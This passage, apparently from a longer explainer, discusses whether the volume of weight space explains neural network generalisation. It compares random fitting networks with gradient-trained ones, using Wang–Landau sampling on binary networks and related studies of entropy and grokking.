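In physics, entropy is the logarithm of the number of arrangements of a system that have a given energy. The methods physicists use to estimate it can also estimate how much of weight space has a given training loss and test accuracy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) describes an early attempt with a small fully connected network that learned to classify points on a spiral. Among the weight settings with no training errors, the most common test accuracy was very high, and it was higher in deeper networks.

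Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended the approach to four learning tasks. They used molecular dynamics, a technique for simulating the motion of atoms, with the weights in place of the atoms' positions, to estimate the volume of weight settings that give each combination of training loss and test performance.

At low training loss, the networks that filled the largest volume of weight space generally did better on new data than networks trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues call this the high-entropy advantage. It was larger in narrow networks, and Pakman and colleagues point out that in one of the four tasks it disappears in wide enough networks.

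This appears to contradict Peleg and Hein, but the two groups studied different sets of networks. Peleg and Hein averaged over all networks with no training errors, while Yang and colleagues, like Chiang and colleagues, looked at the narrower set with low training loss.

### Binary networks with up to 600 images

Pakman and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data explains the contradiction. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images, and Yang and colleagues used more data. To study the range in between, Pakman and colleagues used networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1. They trained three image classifiers, with 75,958, 76,282 and 151,862 weights, on 30, 300 or 600 images in ten classes. The images came from two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (photographs of clothing).

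Guess and Check would never finish here. Coin-flip labels for 30 images in ten classes would be right once in 10³⁰ tries. Pakman and colleagues instead used Wang–Landau sampling, which estimates the number g of weight settings for each combination of training and test accuracy:

1. Start with the estimate g = 1 for every combination, and with any weight setting.
2. Propose a new setting by flipping a few weights, typically three to nine.
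3. Accept it with probability g(current)/g(proposed), or always if this ratio is above 1. The walk therefore avoids combinations that already have a large estimate.
4. Multiply the estimate for the combination where the walk now stands by a factor, at first 2.718.
5. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace the factor by its square root and continue until it is almost 1.

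Suppose 1,000 settings have one accuracy and 10 have another. A walk that accepted every step would spend 99% of its time among the 1,000. To visit both groups equally often, it has to be 100 times less likely to accept a step into the larger group than into the smaller one, and the estimates in step 3 reach that ratio. This took up to 645 hours for the networks of Pakman and colleagues, with four or six walks running on separate graphics processors and exchanging weight settings.

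The estimated number of weight settings that fit the training data peaked at one test accuracy and fell steeply on both sides, so a network picked at random from these settings would almost certainly have a test accuracy near the peak. The table gives the peak accuracy for the smallest network, next to the accuracies that gradient training reached. Gradient descent used all the training images at each step, while SGD used small batches.

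| Dataset | Training images | Random fitting network | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Averaged over all three networks and both datasets, gradient descent outperformed random networks that fit the training data by 27 percentage points with 30 images, 14 with 300 and 11 with 600. SGD outperformed them by 23, 10 and 8 points. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training algorithm matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture's bias matters more as data increase.

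The trend is real, but it doesn't fully reconcile the earlier results:

- Gradient training was still ahead in every case at 600 images, by 5 to 14 points. Yang and colleagues had found the opposite order.
- Most of the change happened between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, SGD's lead grew in three of the six cases.
- Part of the narrowing comes from all the methods getting closer to 100%. For the smallest network on MNIST, random fitting networks made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.
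- For handwritten digits, Yang and colleagues used only 250 training images, fewer than the middle size that Pakman and colleagues studied. The amount of data alone cannot explain why their results differ.

Network size may matter more. The digit classifier of Yang and colleagues had 362 weights, or about 0.7 images per weight. The smallest network of Pakman and colleagues had 0.008 images per weight even with 600 images. This would fit the larger high-entropy advantage in narrow networks, but nobody can separate the two factors using these experiments, which also differ in the type of weights and in whether the researchers required a low loss or only correct labels.

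Mingard and colleagues' result fits the trend, since SGD and random sampling had nearly the same error with 10,000 images. They also found closer agreement between the two as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. However, their task had only two classes, and their random networks were infinitely wide.

The effects of width and depth are even less settled. Pakman and colleagues found that random networks that fit the training data usually generalised better as width increased, and that extra depth had mixed effects. Peleg and Hein's random networks did not improve with width. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, a theoretical study of matrix factorisation, describes the volume hypothesis for wide and deep networks as an open question.

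### Volume as a measure and as an explanation

These experiments test whether volume explains which functions training finds. This is separate from the claim that minus-log volume measures a function's complexity. The volume P(f) depends on the architecture, the prior and the function, but not on the training algorithm. For example, in the network with 81 weight settings, 33 compute the function 0 whether Alice trains with SGD, by guessing or not at all.

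Peleg and Hein's result need not count against volume as a measure. Even if functions with large volumes are simple, and simple functions generalise, random draws can miss the good functions, because the total volume of all the bad functions can be large even if each has a tiny volume. Suppose one good function that fits the data has probability 2^(−20), and 2^20 bad ones that also fit have probability 2^(−30) each. Together the bad functions have probability 2^(−10), so a random fitting network computes the good function only about once in 1,000 draws. But the good function takes 20 bits to describe and each bad one takes 30, so an algorithm that always found the function with the shortest description would find the good one and do much better than random drawing.

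Real tasks have this imbalance too. Of the 2^100 ways to label the 100 test images that Mingard and colleagues used, only about one in 10^25 has three errors or fewer. When the training labels were correct, the functions with few errors had large enough volumes to outweigh their rarity. When 20% of the training images had random labels, the many functions with more errors made up most of the total volume.

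Pakman and colleagues point out that whether a network generalises well depends on the test data as well as the training set, so "settings that generalise well" is not a well-defined region of weight space until someone chooses the test data. They regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of the bias towards simple functions, which they consider more basic.

Training can also miss a large region. In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, from the same group as the molecular-dynamics study, reports an even larger high-entropy advantage than that study did. Gradient training still got trapped in settings that do not generalise, which the researchers compare to a liquid cooling too quickly and becoming glass.

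If SGD found functions exactly in proportion to their volumes, volume would predict the outcome of training but could still be a poor measure of simplicity. In Skalse's polynomial machine, x⁴ has a larger volume than the constant 1, so a training algorithm that followed volume would find x⁴ more often.

A direct test would compare the volumes of individual functions found by SGD with those of functions found by random draws. Mingard and colleagues made this comparison for infinitely wide networks. SGD mostly found functions with large volumes when the labels were correct, but often found functions with small volumes when 20% of the labels were random. Peleg and Hein measured the accuracy and total volume of the networks that fit the training data, so their experiments don't show whether the better functions SGD found had longer or shorter descriptions than those found by random draws.
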